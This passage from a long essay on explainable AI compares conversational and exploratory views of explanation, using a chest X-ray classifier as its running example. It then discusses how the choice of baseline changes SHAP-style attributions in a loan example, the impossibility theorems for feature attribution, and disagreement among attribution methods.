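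The clinician might start with the frame that the program reports every abnormal shadow on a film. The fainter shadow does not fit. She could keep the frame by deciding that the shadow is only a fold of skin. She could adjust it, so that the program reports every *dark* shadow. Or she could replace it with the idea that the program gives each possible disease a score and reports only scores above a cutoff.

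This last frame makes new facts relevant. The nodule score of 0.46 would have meant little to her while she thought of the program as a detector of shadows, but it matters a great deal once she thinks in terms of cutoffs. In *Explaining AI as an Exploratory Process* (2020), Hoffman, Clancey and Mueller call this a closed loop, because the user draws a frame from the data, and that frame determines what counts as further data. A developer therefore cannot simply hand over the relevant facts, because their relevance depends on the frame the user has reached.

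Mueller and colleagues criticize all the other psychological models they examined for giving explanation a clear beginning and end. One of these, by Krull and Anderson, starts when a person notices an event and proceeds through a series of yes-or-no decisions. Mueller and colleagues object that the model is vague about how people formulate the problem and resolve it, which they consider the hard parts. A fixed endpoint also encourages developers to think their job ends when they deliver the explanation. If they measure the clinician's understanding only when she first sees the map, they won't find out that another film contradicted her interpretation a week later.

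The complaint needs some qualification. A trigger is a beginning, and the clinician must at some point stop exploring and treat her patient. Mueller and colleagues themselves recommend giving users the minimum they need, which implies that an explanation can be sufficient. Their point holds if it means that exploration ends when the user understands enough, rather than when the system has delivered the material, and that she may have to start again later.

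### Explaining as abduction

Abduction is reasoning from something surprising to a likely cause, as when a doctor infers measles from a rash. In one formal version, which Hoffman, Clancey and Mueller take from Josephson and Josephson, a hypothesis is probably true if it would explain the facts and no other hypothesis explains them as well.

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce introduced the concept of abduction. Hoffman and colleagues find in his writings an activity with five parts rather than a single step of logic. A person observes something surprising, thinks of one or more possible explanations, judges how plausible they are, settles on one, and then extends it to new cases while remaining ready to give it up. Every part depends on what the person already knows, so two people can reason well from the same facts and reach different conclusions.

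The clinician's four hypotheses about the fainter shadow, from a harmless pattern to a near miss, all fit the same dark patch on the map.

A few simple experiments would help her choose between them. If she covered the shadow and the pneumonia score rose, the program had probably counted it against pneumonia. If she ran some old films with similar but darker shadows and the program reported them, she would have some reason to think it had learned about such shadows. An expert would probably look for tests like these unprompted. Hoffman and colleagues describe a study by Fraser and others, who interviewed a specialist in identifying blood antibodies about cases where the first diagnosis had been wrong. The specialist knew her likely biases, checked how common each condition was, and looked for evidence that might contradict her.

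One reason to involve the user in this reasoning, rather than have a program deliver the best hypothesis, is that the search can be too slow. Hoffman and colleagues cite a proof by Bylander and others that finding a plausible, economical and complete explanation is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method is fast for every large problem. A program may still work well on small problems, such as choosing among four hypotheses about a shadow. The stronger reason to involve the clinician is that she has information the program lacks, such as the patient's history and what the last few films looked like.

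Hoffman and colleagues say that systems that "spoon feed" explanations to users will have limited value. They recommend tools that help users discover and share rules of thumb about when and why a system works well or badly. For example, a radiology department might keep a shared list of the kinds of film on which to ignore the program. Such a list is global, comes from the users themselves, and would not exist if each clinician saw only her own heat maps.

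They also say their analysis explains why some explainable-AI projects succeed more than others. Most systems, they argue, give only local explanations and do not let users explore where the system fails. But they do not compare the results of any projects, so their explanation is a reasonable prediction that experiments on exploration can test.

At some points, the paper's argument also depends on a closer link between explaining and abduction than there is. Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge that the psychologist Tania Lombrozo regards the two as separate phenomena. A clinician can learn from a colleague how cutoffs work without inferring anything from a surprising fact. Abduction describes well what she does when the program puzzles her and nobody is there to ask, but it fits a training session less well.

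### Seventy-three cases of explaining

Peirce's account is about a single reasoner. To learn how one person explains something to another, the team examined records of people doing it. *Explaining Explanation for "Explainable AI"* (Hoffman, Klein and Mueller, 2018) already described an analysis of "naturalistic explanation" cases about computer systems, and Klein and colleagues published their study of 73 archival cases in 2021.

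Klein and colleagues conclude that, besides offering a statement, an explainer has to take the learner's perspective and knowledge into account and find out whether the learner is satisfied. Their model of local explaining begins with a surprise, which the 2019 review would call a trigger. They also report that the cases exposed mistaken beliefs about how explaining happens and what kind of explanation encourages learning.

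Hoffman and colleagues note that global explanations in the collection often included particular instances, and local ones often included some generalisation. For example, a colleague who tells the clinician that the fainter shadow fell below the cutoff explains one output and also teaches her that the program uses cutoffs. In *Evaluating machine-generated explanations*, Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues (2023) call the distinction between global and local explanations convenient but "seductive". They therefore leave it out of their Scorecard, which ranks displays by how well they support a user's own reasoning. A developer who offers separate "why" and "how" buttons may be separating two kinds of explanation that people normally give together.

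An archive of this sort is useful for disproving general claims. If someone claims that people explain complex devices by delivering a finished statement, a few records of people doing something else are enough to refute it. But the archive is a poor guide to how common anything is, because the frequencies in it depend on which cases were collected. For example, a technician who reads a page of the manual, understands the fault and carries on working has received a good explanation, but there was no exchange to record. A collection of cases in which people explain things to each other will tend to leave him out, and so make interaction look more necessary than it is.

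Without a controlled comparison, such records also cannot establish that one way of explaining works better than another. Hoffman, Klein and Mueller wrote in 2018 that their literature review had set the stage for the empirical work. The team therefore had its theory before it turned to the cases, so the cases are not an independent test of it.

The best reply is that experimenters can use the study's two models to decide what to vary, for example whether the explainer asks what the learner already believes. The study was not meant to measure effects. This is a good defence of the method, but it doesn't show whether a machine has to do what a human explainer does, or whether a well-written page would serve most users just as well.

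### Whether an explanation has to work for someone

Suppose a developer writes an accurate account of why the pneumonia program misses faint shadows, and files it in a folder that no clinician ever opens. According to Mueller and colleagues, the account is only a candidate explanation, because it has had no effect on anybody. Many people would find it strange that the account should become an explanation only when a clinician reads it. It is already correct and answers a clear question, and a clinician who opened the folder tomorrow would understand it at once.

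A critic might object that Mueller and colleagues have defined successful communication rather than explanation. Everyday speech gives this objection some support, since a teacher can say without contradicting herself that she explained the proof twice and the pupil still did not follow. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) quotes Hilton's remark that someone explains something *to* someone. This supports the idea that explaining needs a recipient, but not that the recipient must understand.

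One reply is to limit the claim to psychological explanation, as Hoffman and colleagues do in their Scorecard paper, where they distinguish it from formal or scientific explanation. The account in the folder could then be a scientific explanation that has not yet explained anything to anyone in the psychological sense. This removes much of the conflict with Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who are interested in what a network computes. But the limited claim is weaker than the one in the 2019 review, which denies that text or diagrams are explanations in themselves and does not restrict this to one kind of explanation.

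A better reply is to judge the material by what it would do if someone used it. A key's ability to open a lock depends on the lock too, but the key has that ability before anyone turns it. In the same way, the developer's account would explain the program's behaviour to a clinician who knows what a cutoff is, has a few minutes to read and wants to know about faint shadows, whether or not she ever opens the folder. This reply keeps all four conditions and avoids the strange consequence.

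This version moves the naturalistic view closer to its rival, because a developer could test an account on representative clinicians and then store it as a finished product. But the developer would have to state which users the account is for, which question it answers and in what situation. A developer who supplies the same heat map to every hospital would therefore have to do more before calling it an explanation.

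The four conditions may also make the theory too easy to defend, because a developer can credit the display when it works and blame the user's knowledge when it fails. Controlled comparisons limit this. If clinicians with different backgrounds and goals all misread the same map in the same way, the map is probably at fault. Some faults also matter regardless of who the user is. For example, guided backpropagation failed Adebayo and colleagues' test with randomised weights, so it was a poor choice for anyone who wanted to know what the network had learned.

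The most difficult question is what counts as a good effect. A soothing falsehood can satisfy a user, so satisfaction alone does not make something an explanation. Mueller and colleagues themselves list evidence that people accept explanations with gaps and overestimate how well they understand the things around them. Klein and colleagues say that an explainer must find out whether the learner is satisfied, but this can only be part of the job. Under the stricter tests in the 2019 review, a user who has received a successful explanation can predict what the system will do, account for its errors, judge when to rely on it and explain it to somebody else. A clinician who believed a soothing falsehood about the program would usually fail at least one of these tests.

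But she would not always fail. "It doubles twice" was false of the program that added four copies of a number, but it correctly predicted every output. A user who believed it could pass any test of prediction and would rely on the program exactly as much as she should. Mueller and colleagues include truthfulness among the features of a good explanation, but they allow that inaccurate explanations sometimes work better for some users and purposes. Excluding the statement about doubling therefore requires a separate standard of accuracy, which has to be checked by comparing the statement with the program rather than by testing the user.

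## The view that explaining is a conversation built by both sides

An accurate statement can still be the wrong thing to tell someone, as Hilton showed with an example about a watch. A hammer hits the watch and the watch breaks, so the hammer seems to explain the damage. Then we learn that the blow was part of a routine factory test. Since other watches survive the same blow, a fault in the glass now seems a better explanation. Participants in Hilton's experiments who learned about the test rated the hammer explanation as less informative, less relevant and less good, but still thought it was true.

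In a second example, participants read about a man with lung cancer whose factory had nine times the cancer rate of comparable industries. When they learned that he smoked heavily and that lung cancer ran in his family, they became less confident that the factory had caused his illness. New information can therefore weaken an explanation by casting doubt on it, as here, or by making it irrelevant, as with the watch.

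Hilton argues that every why-question is contrastive, with an unstated "rather than". At first, people want to know why the watch broke rather than staying whole. After they hear about the factory test, they want to know why it broke when other watches did not. Hilton therefore divides explaining into two stages. In hypothesis generation, the explainer looks for the account that is most probably true. In explanation tuning, the explainer uses that account to answer a particular person's question. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather stiffened the rubber seals in a booster rocket. Someone who asks what was wrong with the design should hear about the seals, while someone who asks why this launch failed when others succeeded should hear about the cold. Both answers come from the same causal account and are equally likely to be true.

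Tuning follows rules of conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice set out in 1975. Grice held that people who talk to exchange information are cooperating, so they expect each other to say only what they believe and have evidence for (quality), give as much information as the listener needs and no more (quantity), keep to what is relevant (relation) and be clear (manner).

People seem to apply the expectations of conversation even to written information. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment in which Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict a student's grades. Some participants learned only how many hours he studied each week, either 3 or 31. Others also received irrelevant facts about him and made less extreme predictions. In a later experiment, this effect disappeared when the researchers said they had picked the facts at random. Participants in the first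 experiment had apparently assumed that nobody would mention a fact without a reason.

The same assumption could explain why a clinician might find a dark area on a heat map reassuring. If a helpful colleague discussed the red patch and ignored the fainter shadow, the clinician would get the impression that the shadow was harmless.

A defender of the output view could accept nearly all of this. She would say that hypothesis generation produces the finding and that tuning is the separate presentation step that Zhong describes. The two views differ on how an explainer learns what a particular listener needs, and on whether the explainer can learn it in advance.

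### What the explainer has to know about the listener

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review by the computer scientist Tim Miller, draws on more than 250 social science publications. Miller distinguishes two processes and a product, all of which people call explanation. The cognitive process is working out the causes of an event and selecting a few of them, and the product is the explanation that results. The social process is the interaction through which the explainer gives the explainee, the person who wants to understand, enough knowledge to grasp the causes. A program that computes and displays a heat map has done some of the cognitive work and delivered a product, but it has hardly begun the social process.

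An experiment by Slugoski and others shows how much the listener can affect an explanation. Participants read a police report about George, who was charged with assault after a school fight. The report described both George and the circumstances of the fight. Each participant then explained the assault to another person, who was really one of the researchers. Some participants believed this person already knew about George, while others believed he knew about the circumstances. They tended to mention whichever cause they thought he did not know. Everyone had the same facts, so the difference came from what participants believed about their listener.

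Whether a statement is an explanation or an argument can depend on what the listener already accepts. Miller cites an example from Antaki and Leudar: "The water is hot because the central heating is on." This is an explanation for someone who knows that the water is hot, but an argument for someone who doubts it. Similarly, a clinician who accepts the diagnosis of pneumonia can treat the heat map as an explanation of it. If she doubts the diagnosis, she will see the map as an attempt to persuade her and may want to challenge it.

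The conversational view depends heavily on common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that two parties share and know they share. Fisher (2025), in *Adaptive Explanations*, a dissertation from Paderborn University, stresses that the parties must know they share it. Two people can both know something without realising that the other knows it too. For example, a developer and a clinician may both know that heat maps leave out evidence against a diagnosis. If neither knows that the other knows this, the developer may waste time explaining it, or the clinician may wonder whether she is expected to rely on the map's dark areas.

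Clark and Brennan described in 1991 how people build common ground as they talk, a process they called grounding. The speaker and listener both look for evidence, such as a nod or a sensible next question, that the listener has understood well enough for their current purpose.

A 2004 experiment by Clark and Krych suggests what can happen without such evidence. One person told another how to build Lego models, and in one condition the instructions were on tape, so neither could respond to the other. Rohlfing, Cimiano and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation as a Social Practice*, report that pairs who could not monitor each other at all made eight times as many errors as pairs who could. Taped instructions are much like a one-shot explanation, so this result supports the conversational view. But copying a Lego model is different from understanding a classifier, and Rohlfing and colleagues say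 that researchers still need to check whether findings about conversation in general hold for explanations.

### Monitoring and scaffolding

Rohlfing and colleagues, whose group includes linguists, psychologists, sociologists and computer scientists, use the term "co-construction" for building an explanation together. They accept that an explanation should suit its recipient, but they do not think a developer can achieve this just by recording the recipient's job, expertise and preferences beforehand. The recipient's understanding changes during the conversation, and she may discover one gap in her knowledge only when an answer fills another.

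Rohlfing and colleagues therefore disagree with Miller, who describes the social process of explaining as a transfer of knowledge. They see transfer as only part of a larger activity. They cite the linguist Miriam Morek, who identified five jobs that people do together when one explains something to another: establishing that the topic is relevant, settling what needs explaining, setting out the procedures, concepts or causes, closing the explanation, and moving on to other talk. A heat map is meant only to set out causes, after somebody else has decided what needs explaining.

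The explainer has two main tasks in this framework. She monitors the explainee for signs of what he has understood, partly understood or misunderstood. She also scaffolds, which means giving temporary support pitched slightly above what he can manage alone and withdrawing it as he improves. The idea comes from research on how adults help children. In one study that Rohlfing and colleagues describe, parents demonstrating an action made larger movements when their child's attention began to drift.

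Rohlfing and colleagues express this process in symbols, which can be simplified slightly as follows. Let C(t) be the explainee's understanding at time t. The explainer cannot observe C(t), so she forms an estimate of it, M(t), from what the explainee says and does. She also has a goal, G(t), which is what she wants him to understand. At each step she compares the two:

gap = Δ(G(t), M(t))

The explainer then chooses her next action to reduce the gap. All three quantities depend on t because the explainee learns, the explainer revises her estimate, and either can change the topic.

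If the chest X-ray program could take part in such a conversation, the clinician might type, "Why didn't you report the shadow at the top of the left lung?" The program's record shows that she has used it for two weeks and has read the help page on cutoffs, so M(t) includes the fact that a finding must pass a cutoff. G(t) is for her to understand that the shadow just missed the cutoff. The gap between M(t) and G(t) is small, so the program answers briefly that the shadow scored 0.46 for a nodule and the cutoff is 0.50.

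"So there's a 46 per cent chance that it's a nodule," she replies. M(t) was wrong. She understands cutoffs but has mistaken the score for a probability, and nothing in her record or question suggested this. The program detects the mistake only because she says how she understood the score.

The system updates M(t) and gives her more support. It tells her that the score only ranks films, and that radiologists found a nodule in about one in nine earlier films with scores between 0.45 and 0.50. This is scaffolding because it helps her use a score she could not interpret by restating it as a frequency.

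She then writes, "That's low enough to wait, unless it has grown. Did you look at last year's film?" Her question changes the topic from why the program left out the shadow to whether it accounts for changes over time, so G(t) changes too. It also shows what she is trying to decide, which helps the program give her a useful answer. Rohlfing and colleagues say that scaffolding can go in both directions. The program replies that it scores each film separately, and displays last year's film beside the new one. She compares them and sees no growth. The next time she asks about a near miss, the program gives only the score and the cutoff, because she no longer needs the frequency.

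A fixed display could have done part of this. If clinicians often mistake scores for probabilities, the developer could print a warning beside every score. The developer would find it harder to anticipate her question about last year's film, which she thought of only because of the previous answer.

The example also makes monitoring look easier than it is, because the clinician stated her mistake in one sentence. Rohlfing and colleagues leave open how an explainer should infer understanding from weaker signals or calculate the gap. Miller describes a more direct method, proposed by the philosopher Douglas Walton, in which the explainer asks questions that the explainee can answer only by applying what he has learned. The program could ask the clinician what it would have done with a score of 0.51. This might work in a training session, but few clinicians would accept being tested while a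 patient was waiting.

### How expert systems handled follow-up questions

Programmers first met these problems in expert systems. MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. It worked through several hundred if-then rules, asking the doctor for facts about the patient. If the doctor typed "why" in reply to a question, MYCIN displayed the rule that needed the fact. If she typed "how" after it reached a conclusion, it displayed the rules that had led there. These answers were faithful, because MYCIN did use those rules, but they only restated them.

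Clancey, who later joined DARPA's psychology team, discovered how much MYCIN's rules omitted when he tried to teach medical students with them. One rule advised against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, but didn't mention that the drug can stain growing teeth. Another rule checked that the patient was an adult before it considered alcoholism, so that the program would not ask whether a small child was an alcoholic. A student who typed "why" could see the condition about age but not its purpose. Clancey's 1983 analysis showed that a program can report its own steps correctly and still lack the knowledge needed to make sense of them.

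Storing the missing reasons would have let MYCIN answer the student's first question, but would not have helped if the student didn't understand the answer. Moore and Swartout addressed this problem in the late 1980s. Their system planned each answer around a goal, such as making the user aware of a difference between two methods, and then kept the plan. If the user asked a follow-up question or typed "Huh?", the system looked up the goal of the part that had failed and tried another way to achieve it, such as giving an example.

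Moore and Paris rejected fixed templates for explanations because, Miller reports, they thought templates were too rigid to let a system recover from a misunderstanding. Cawsey's EDGE system, from the same period, kept a model of what the user knew and how expert they were. It updated the model during the conversation, for instance when the user asked for clarification, and it could deal with an interruption before returning to its main explanation.

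These systems showed that software could hold an explanatory conversation in a narrow field, but not how much users gained from it. Miller notes that Cawsey's evaluation was anecdotal and involved only a few people. The systems also relied on knowledge their developers had written down. A program that talks about a neural network has no such knowledge to draw on, so it has to analyse the network to find each answer. Otherwise, it may produce one that merely sounds right.

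### How people explain things to each other

Conversations between people give some idea of how much each side normally contributes to an explanation. In *Mama Always Had a Way of Explaining Things So I Could Understand*, Wachsmuth and Alshomary (2022) collected 65 conversations from *5 Levels*, a *Wired* video series. In each video, an expert explains a topic such as blockchain or black holes to a child, a teenager, an undergraduate, a graduate student and a colleague. Five annotators labelled each of the 1,550 turns by what the speaker was doing.

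| Move | Share of explainers' turns | Share of explainees' turns |
|---|---|---|
| Giving an explanation | 51.8% | 35.5% |
| Asking for an explanation | 5.9% | 12.5% |
| Testing prior knowledge | 14.1% | 0.1% |
| Testing understanding | 7.1% | 0.0% |
| Giving feedback | 7.7% | 29.5% |
| Signalling understanding | 4.7% | 13.7% |
| Signalling a failure to understand | 0.1% | 2.1% |

Explainees gave explanations almost three times as often as they asked for them. In the conversation about blockchain, the expert asks a five-year-old what trade is. The child suggests it means taking turns, or giving up most of what you want. The expert responds to this idea and uses trading with other children to introduce blockchain. The child's attempt at an explanation gives the expert an idea to build on, which a question would not have done.

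The conversations also changed with the explainee's expertise. Statements of information made up 34.0 per cent of turns with children and 52.9 per cent with colleagues, while feedback fell from 25.6 to 9.5 per cent. Related topics came up in 8.4 per cent of turns with children and 30.9 per cent with colleagues.

These figures should be read cautiously because the annotators agreed only moderately about the moves, scoring 0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the explaining by explainees also came from colleagues, who were already experts in the subject. Because the series required a conversation and nobody tested what the explainees learned, the corpus shows how people behave when they explain in conversation, but not whether conversation works better than a lecture or a page of text.

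Explainees signalled that they had not understood in only 16 of their 760 turns. They may have shown some confusion in other ways, such as by giving a wrong answer or a hesitant "yeah". A program that waited for users to say they were lost would probably miss much of their confusion.

Fisher looks more closely at what explainees contribute. One of her data sets consists of hospital consultations about children's operations, where the explanations had real consequences. In 11 of these consultations, long stretches by one speaker alternated with dialogue, and each consultation began with the doctor doing the talking. So even a doctor who is ready to answer questions may start with something close to a prepared explanation. The conversational view can allow for this as long as the family can interrupt and the doctor adjusts what comes next.

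Fisher also uses three studies in which one person explains a game to another. In the first, the explainees took an active part. In the second, the researchers trained them to give only neutral signals, such as "mm-hm", and in the third, to contribute substantive questions and comments. These studies are a better test than a collection of existing conversations, because the researchers changed the explainee's behaviour on purpose and measured how the explainer responded. But an explainer may say different things to an active listener without the listener understanding any more. Another of her data sets comes closer to measuring understanding, because it links the questions explainees asked with the words they later recalled. Even so, a curious person might both ask more and remember more, without the questions improving recall.

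In 2009, Frazier, Gelman and Wellman studied how preschool children responded when adults answered their "how" and "why" questions. Children who received an explanation tended to agree or ask something further. Those whose answer explained nothing tended to repeat the question or suggest their own explanation. This supports the idea that the person receiving an explanation steers it. A child who asks again is rejecting the answer and giving the adult another chance, which a clinician cannot do with a heat map.

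### A partner or a tool

On both the conversational and naturalistic views, delivering a heat map does not complete an explanation, but the views differ over whether the user needs a partner. Suppose the clinician covers the fainter shadow, sees the nodule score fall, and works out that the program had counted the shadow as evidence for a nodule. On the naturalistic view, she has explained something to herself by exploring. Rohlfing and colleagues' framework does not describe this case well, because no explainer is estimating what she understands or choosing what to show her next.

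Miller's version of the conversational view is broader because it includes nonverbal questions and answers. A user could ask a question by selecting part of an image and receive a picture in reply. By that standard, covering the shadow might count as asking a question, and the new score as an answer. But the program doesn't estimate how the clinician understands the score, so it would respond in exactly the same way if she mistook it for a probability.

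A clinician who explores alone can repeat the same misunderstanding on every film, since nothing in the scores corrects it. A program that models what she knows can get it wrong. If it treats her silence as a sign that she understands cutoffs, it may leave out the one fact she needs, and she may never find out. Exploring alone avoids this risk because it does not depend on an accurate model of what she knows.

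The views differ less in practice, because Mueller and colleagues also want systems to adapt to their users. But they see a good partner as one of several ways to help someone understand, while Rohlfing and colleagues hold that explaining consists of the exchange between partners. A tool for testing altered films would therefore be a complete success on the naturalistic view if clinicians learned what they needed from it. Rohlfing and colleagues would have to call what the tool does something other than explaining, or treat its designer as an absent partner.

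### People also learn from writing

Books are an obvious difficulty for the conversational view, since people learn a great deal from them even though the writer doesn't monitor the reader. The people who write online answers mostly don't either. On the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, for example, people ask for simple explanations and strangers write them. Wachsmuth and Alshomary mention a collection of 270,000 threads from the forum and note that it contains no explaining dialogues with several turns on each side.

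Zemla and others used explanations from this forum, among other sources, in a 2017 study of what people value in everyday explanations. Participants judged written explanations that they had not helped write. They preferred complex ones that described more causal mechanisms, which also counts against a simple reading of Grice's advice to say no more than necessary. If readers value a long answer to somebody else's question, an explanation can be good without coming from a conversation with each reader.

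Defenders of the conversational view can point out that these answers are less one-sided than they look. Each responds to a question that someone asked in their own words, and the writer can tell from the forum's name what level to aim for. A textbook author may have taught the subject for years and learned where students go wrong. Both writers know something about their readers, whereas the software that draws a heat map has no question to answer and no record of how earlier readers misread its maps. Participants' ratings are also weak evidence of understanding.

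These replies count against the idea that a heat map is as good as a textbook, but they do not show that every explanation needs a live exchange. A reader can reread a difficult page, work through an example and understand it by herself. Clark and Brennan themselves noted that a reader can go back over writing, while speech fades. This leaves a more limited claim, that conversation is most useful when an explainer cannot predict what a person will ask or misunderstand. Where misunderstandings are common and predictable, a developer could talk to clinicians while designing the display, then give everyone the same well-written page.

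A further objection is that machines need not imitate human conversation. A program can score a hundred altered films in the time it takes a colleague to describe one, and a clinician may prefer a graph of the results to a chat. Miller answers that the rules of conversation apply to graphs as well, since a good graph is also accurate, relevant and no more detailed than necessary. He also cites de Graaf and Malle's argument that people attribute human traits to artificial agents, and so will expect them to explain themselves as people do. That expectation is a reason to study human explanations, but it does not mean that imitating them will produce the most understanding.

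People may behave differently with a machine. Rohlfing and colleagues note that a person receiving an explanation eventually comes under pressure to show understanding, and that this pressure may be weaker with an artificial system. They cite a study by Howley and others in which students asked more questions when learning with a robot than with a human teacher. If clinicians did the same, a program would have more evidence of what they misunderstood than a human colleague usually gets. Experiments with conversational explainers could test whether the program can use that evidence well.

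## Whether an attribution can explain before the user's question is known

Suppose a lender scores each applicant as yearly income minus twice debts, both in thousands, and approves anyone who scores 20 or more. An applicant with an income of 40 and debts of 20 scores 0, so the lender refuses her. She wants to know the main reason.

To answer with a feature attribution, the lender has to compare her with a baseline. The arithmetic is easy because the scoring rule is linear, meaning that it only adds up weighted features. According to *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023), each SHAP value for a linear model is the feature's weight multiplied by the gap between the person's value and the average one. If the average applicant has an income of 60 and debts of 15, the refused applicant's income contributes 1 × (40 − 60) = −20 and her debts contribute −2 × (20 − 15) = −10. The same calculation works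 for other baselines:

| Baseline | Income | Debts | Score | Her income contributes | Her debts contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average applicant | 60 | 15 | 30 | −20 | −10 |
| A similar applicant whom the lender approved | 42 | 8 | 26 | −2 | −24 |
| The applicant herself, with debts just low enough for approval | 40 | 10 | 20 | 0 | −20 |

All three attributions are correct. The contributions in each row add up to the difference between her score and the baseline's. The scoring rule, the applicant and the method are the same in all three. But the main reason is her income if the lender compares her with the average applicant, and her debts if it compares her with the similar applicant.

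Each baseline corresponds to a different contrastive question. The average-applicant baseline suits "Why did I score lower than a typical applicant?", while the similar-applicant baseline suits "Why did you refuse me when you approved someone who earns about the same?" A lender who sends every refused applicant an attribution has therefore already picked a question for them, perhaps just by accepting the software's default baseline.

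This matters because US creditors must disclose the principal reasons for denying an application, according to *Interp 9*, a commentary by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Based on the arithmetic alone, this lender could name either income or debts as the principal reason. Its choice may affect whether the applicant looks for a better-paid job or starts paying off debts.

### Baselines as implicit contrasts

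In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) noticed that several methods use the same Shapley formula but give very different attributions for the same prediction, even when computed exactly. They traced the differences to the inputs each method uses for comparison.

One of their examples is a model that recommends applicants for a removals job only if they are both male and good lifters. Nine in ten applicants are men and half are good lifters. KernelSHAP, a common version of SHAP, compares a successful applicant with the actual applicants and gives 0.05 to his sex and 0.45 to his lifting. IME, an older method, compares him with every possible combination of the two features, weighted equally, and gives 0.375 to each. KernelSHAP gives his sex little credit because most applicants are men, even though the model would reject any woman. Its figures would suit an applicant who wants to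 know why he was chosen over the others, but they could mislead an auditor looking for sex discrimination.

Merrick and Taly also proved that an attribution against a whole population is the average of separate attributions against each of its members. Large positive and negative attributions can therefore cancel out. They trained a model to predict hourly bicycle rentals and examined one prediction of 210. The hour of the day contributed only 3 rentals on average, but it had the largest attribution of any feature in over 60 per cent of the individual comparisons, mostly cancelling out because some were positive and others negative. The average would not give a useful answer to someone who asked why the model predicted more rentals than at some quieter hour.

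The choice of baseline does not always change the main reason. Merrick and Taly also studied a model of default risk trained on data from the online lender Lending Club. The model rejected one high-income borrower. When she was compared with all applicants, the number of accounts she had recently opened contributed 0.10 to her risk score, while her credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each contributed 0.00. When she was compared only with accepted applicants, her recent accounts contributed 0.11, and the other three contributed between 0.02 and 0.03 each. Recent accounts contributed the most in both cases, but the comparison with all applicants would have led her to think that her debts had played no part.

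Sundararajan and Najmi see the baseline as a way to fit an attribution to its purpose. If an applicant who was refused a loan wants to know what she can do, they suggest giving the baseline her own values for anything she cannot change, such as her age. Those features then get an attribution of zero, as income does in the last row of the loan table. They admit that choosing a baseline and keeping it in mind puts an extra burden on people, and that sometimes no baseline is clearly better than another.

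A neutral baseline would avoid the problem, but one is hard to find. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data, such as loan records, rarely have one, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can change the attributions fundamentally. An all-black image is not a neutral baseline for an X-ray, because black means that nothing blocked the beam. Using one compares the X-ray with a film of empty air. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, points out that different baselines can serve different scientific questions.

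Even without a baseline, whether an attribution explains depends on the user's question. The gradient of the lender's score is +1 for income and −2 for debts. These figures show how the applicant's score would change if her income or debts changed slightly, which is useful for planning repayments. They cannot explain what set her apart from anyone else, because they are the same for every applicant.

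### What the impossibility theorems rule out

With a linear rule, an applicant who knows the baseline can work out the rule from the attribution. Her debts were 12 thousand higher than the similar applicant's and contributed −24, so each extra thousand of debt lowers her score by two points. The loan example therefore shows only that an attribution can be irrelevant to her question. With a neural network, the attribution may also fail to answer her question even if the developer knew the question in advance.

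Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for questions about what a model would do if a feature changed. For example, a refused applicant might ask whether a higher income would raise her score, or a radiologist might ask whether the program is sensitive to a watermark on the film. Their main theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The attribution method is complete, which is another name for efficiency. It is also linear: if the model just adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.
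- The feature can vary continuously around the person's value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of values she is asking about.
- The type of model is flexible enough to behave one way within that range and another way outside it. Neural networks of moderate size are.

Two lenders who look only at income illustrate the proof. Both give 10 points for an income of 40 and 30 points for an income of 60. With a baseline of 60, completeness requires the attribution for an applicant who earns 40 to equal the whole difference, −20, at both lenders. One lender's points rise steadily with income, while the other's fall to 5 at an income of 45 before climbing. A small pay rise would therefore help her with the first lender and hurt her with the second, but she cannot tell from the −20 which lender she is dealing with. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions,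 for any attribution and any behaviour near the person's values, some model has both.

They state the result in terms of sensitivity, the chance of detecting a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity, the chance of not reporting it when the model lacks it. Both refer to the worst case among all the models considered. For any test that uses only the attribution,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

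A coin toss already achieves this, with 50 per cent for each. A positive attribution therefore does not guarantee that raising the feature would raise the output, and an attribution of zero does not guarantee that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials in which Liu and others concluded that rules with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the measured survival benefit, an inference that isn't valid in general.

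Networks trained on real data may rarely behave as badly as the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They varied one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted how the output changed. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method beat guessing on images.

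The image results are less worrying than they sound, because the features in those tests were single pixels and clinicians don't ask what would happen if one pixel were brighter. The tabular results are more relevant to a refused applicant, whose questions are usually about one feature at a time.

Bilodeau and colleagues advise practitioners to define the task first and then query the model directly. If someone wants to know whether a feature affects the output, a tester can change the feature and run the model again. They give a formula for the chance of detecting an effect with n such runs at random values:

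1 − (1 − 2ε/Lδ)ⁿ

Here ε is the smallest change in output that matters, δ is how far the feature may move, and L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. If ε is 0.01, δ is 0.05 and L is 1, the formula becomes 1 − 0.6ⁿ, so five runs would give a 92 per cent chance of detecting the effect, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed rises steeply when several features can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, would need roughly 20,000 runs for a chance of over 90 per cent.

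This advice resembles the naturalistic view, although Bilodeau and colleagues reached it through mathematics rather than by studying users. Under both, someone has to decide what an explanation is for before anyone can choose a good one. But Bilodeau and colleagues' tasks are questions about a model, and a developer or regulator could set them without consulting users.

### When attribution methods disagree

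Data scientists often run into this problem as a conflict between methods. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used attributions at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. They minded if two methods named different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but not if only the numbers differed, since the methods use different scales.

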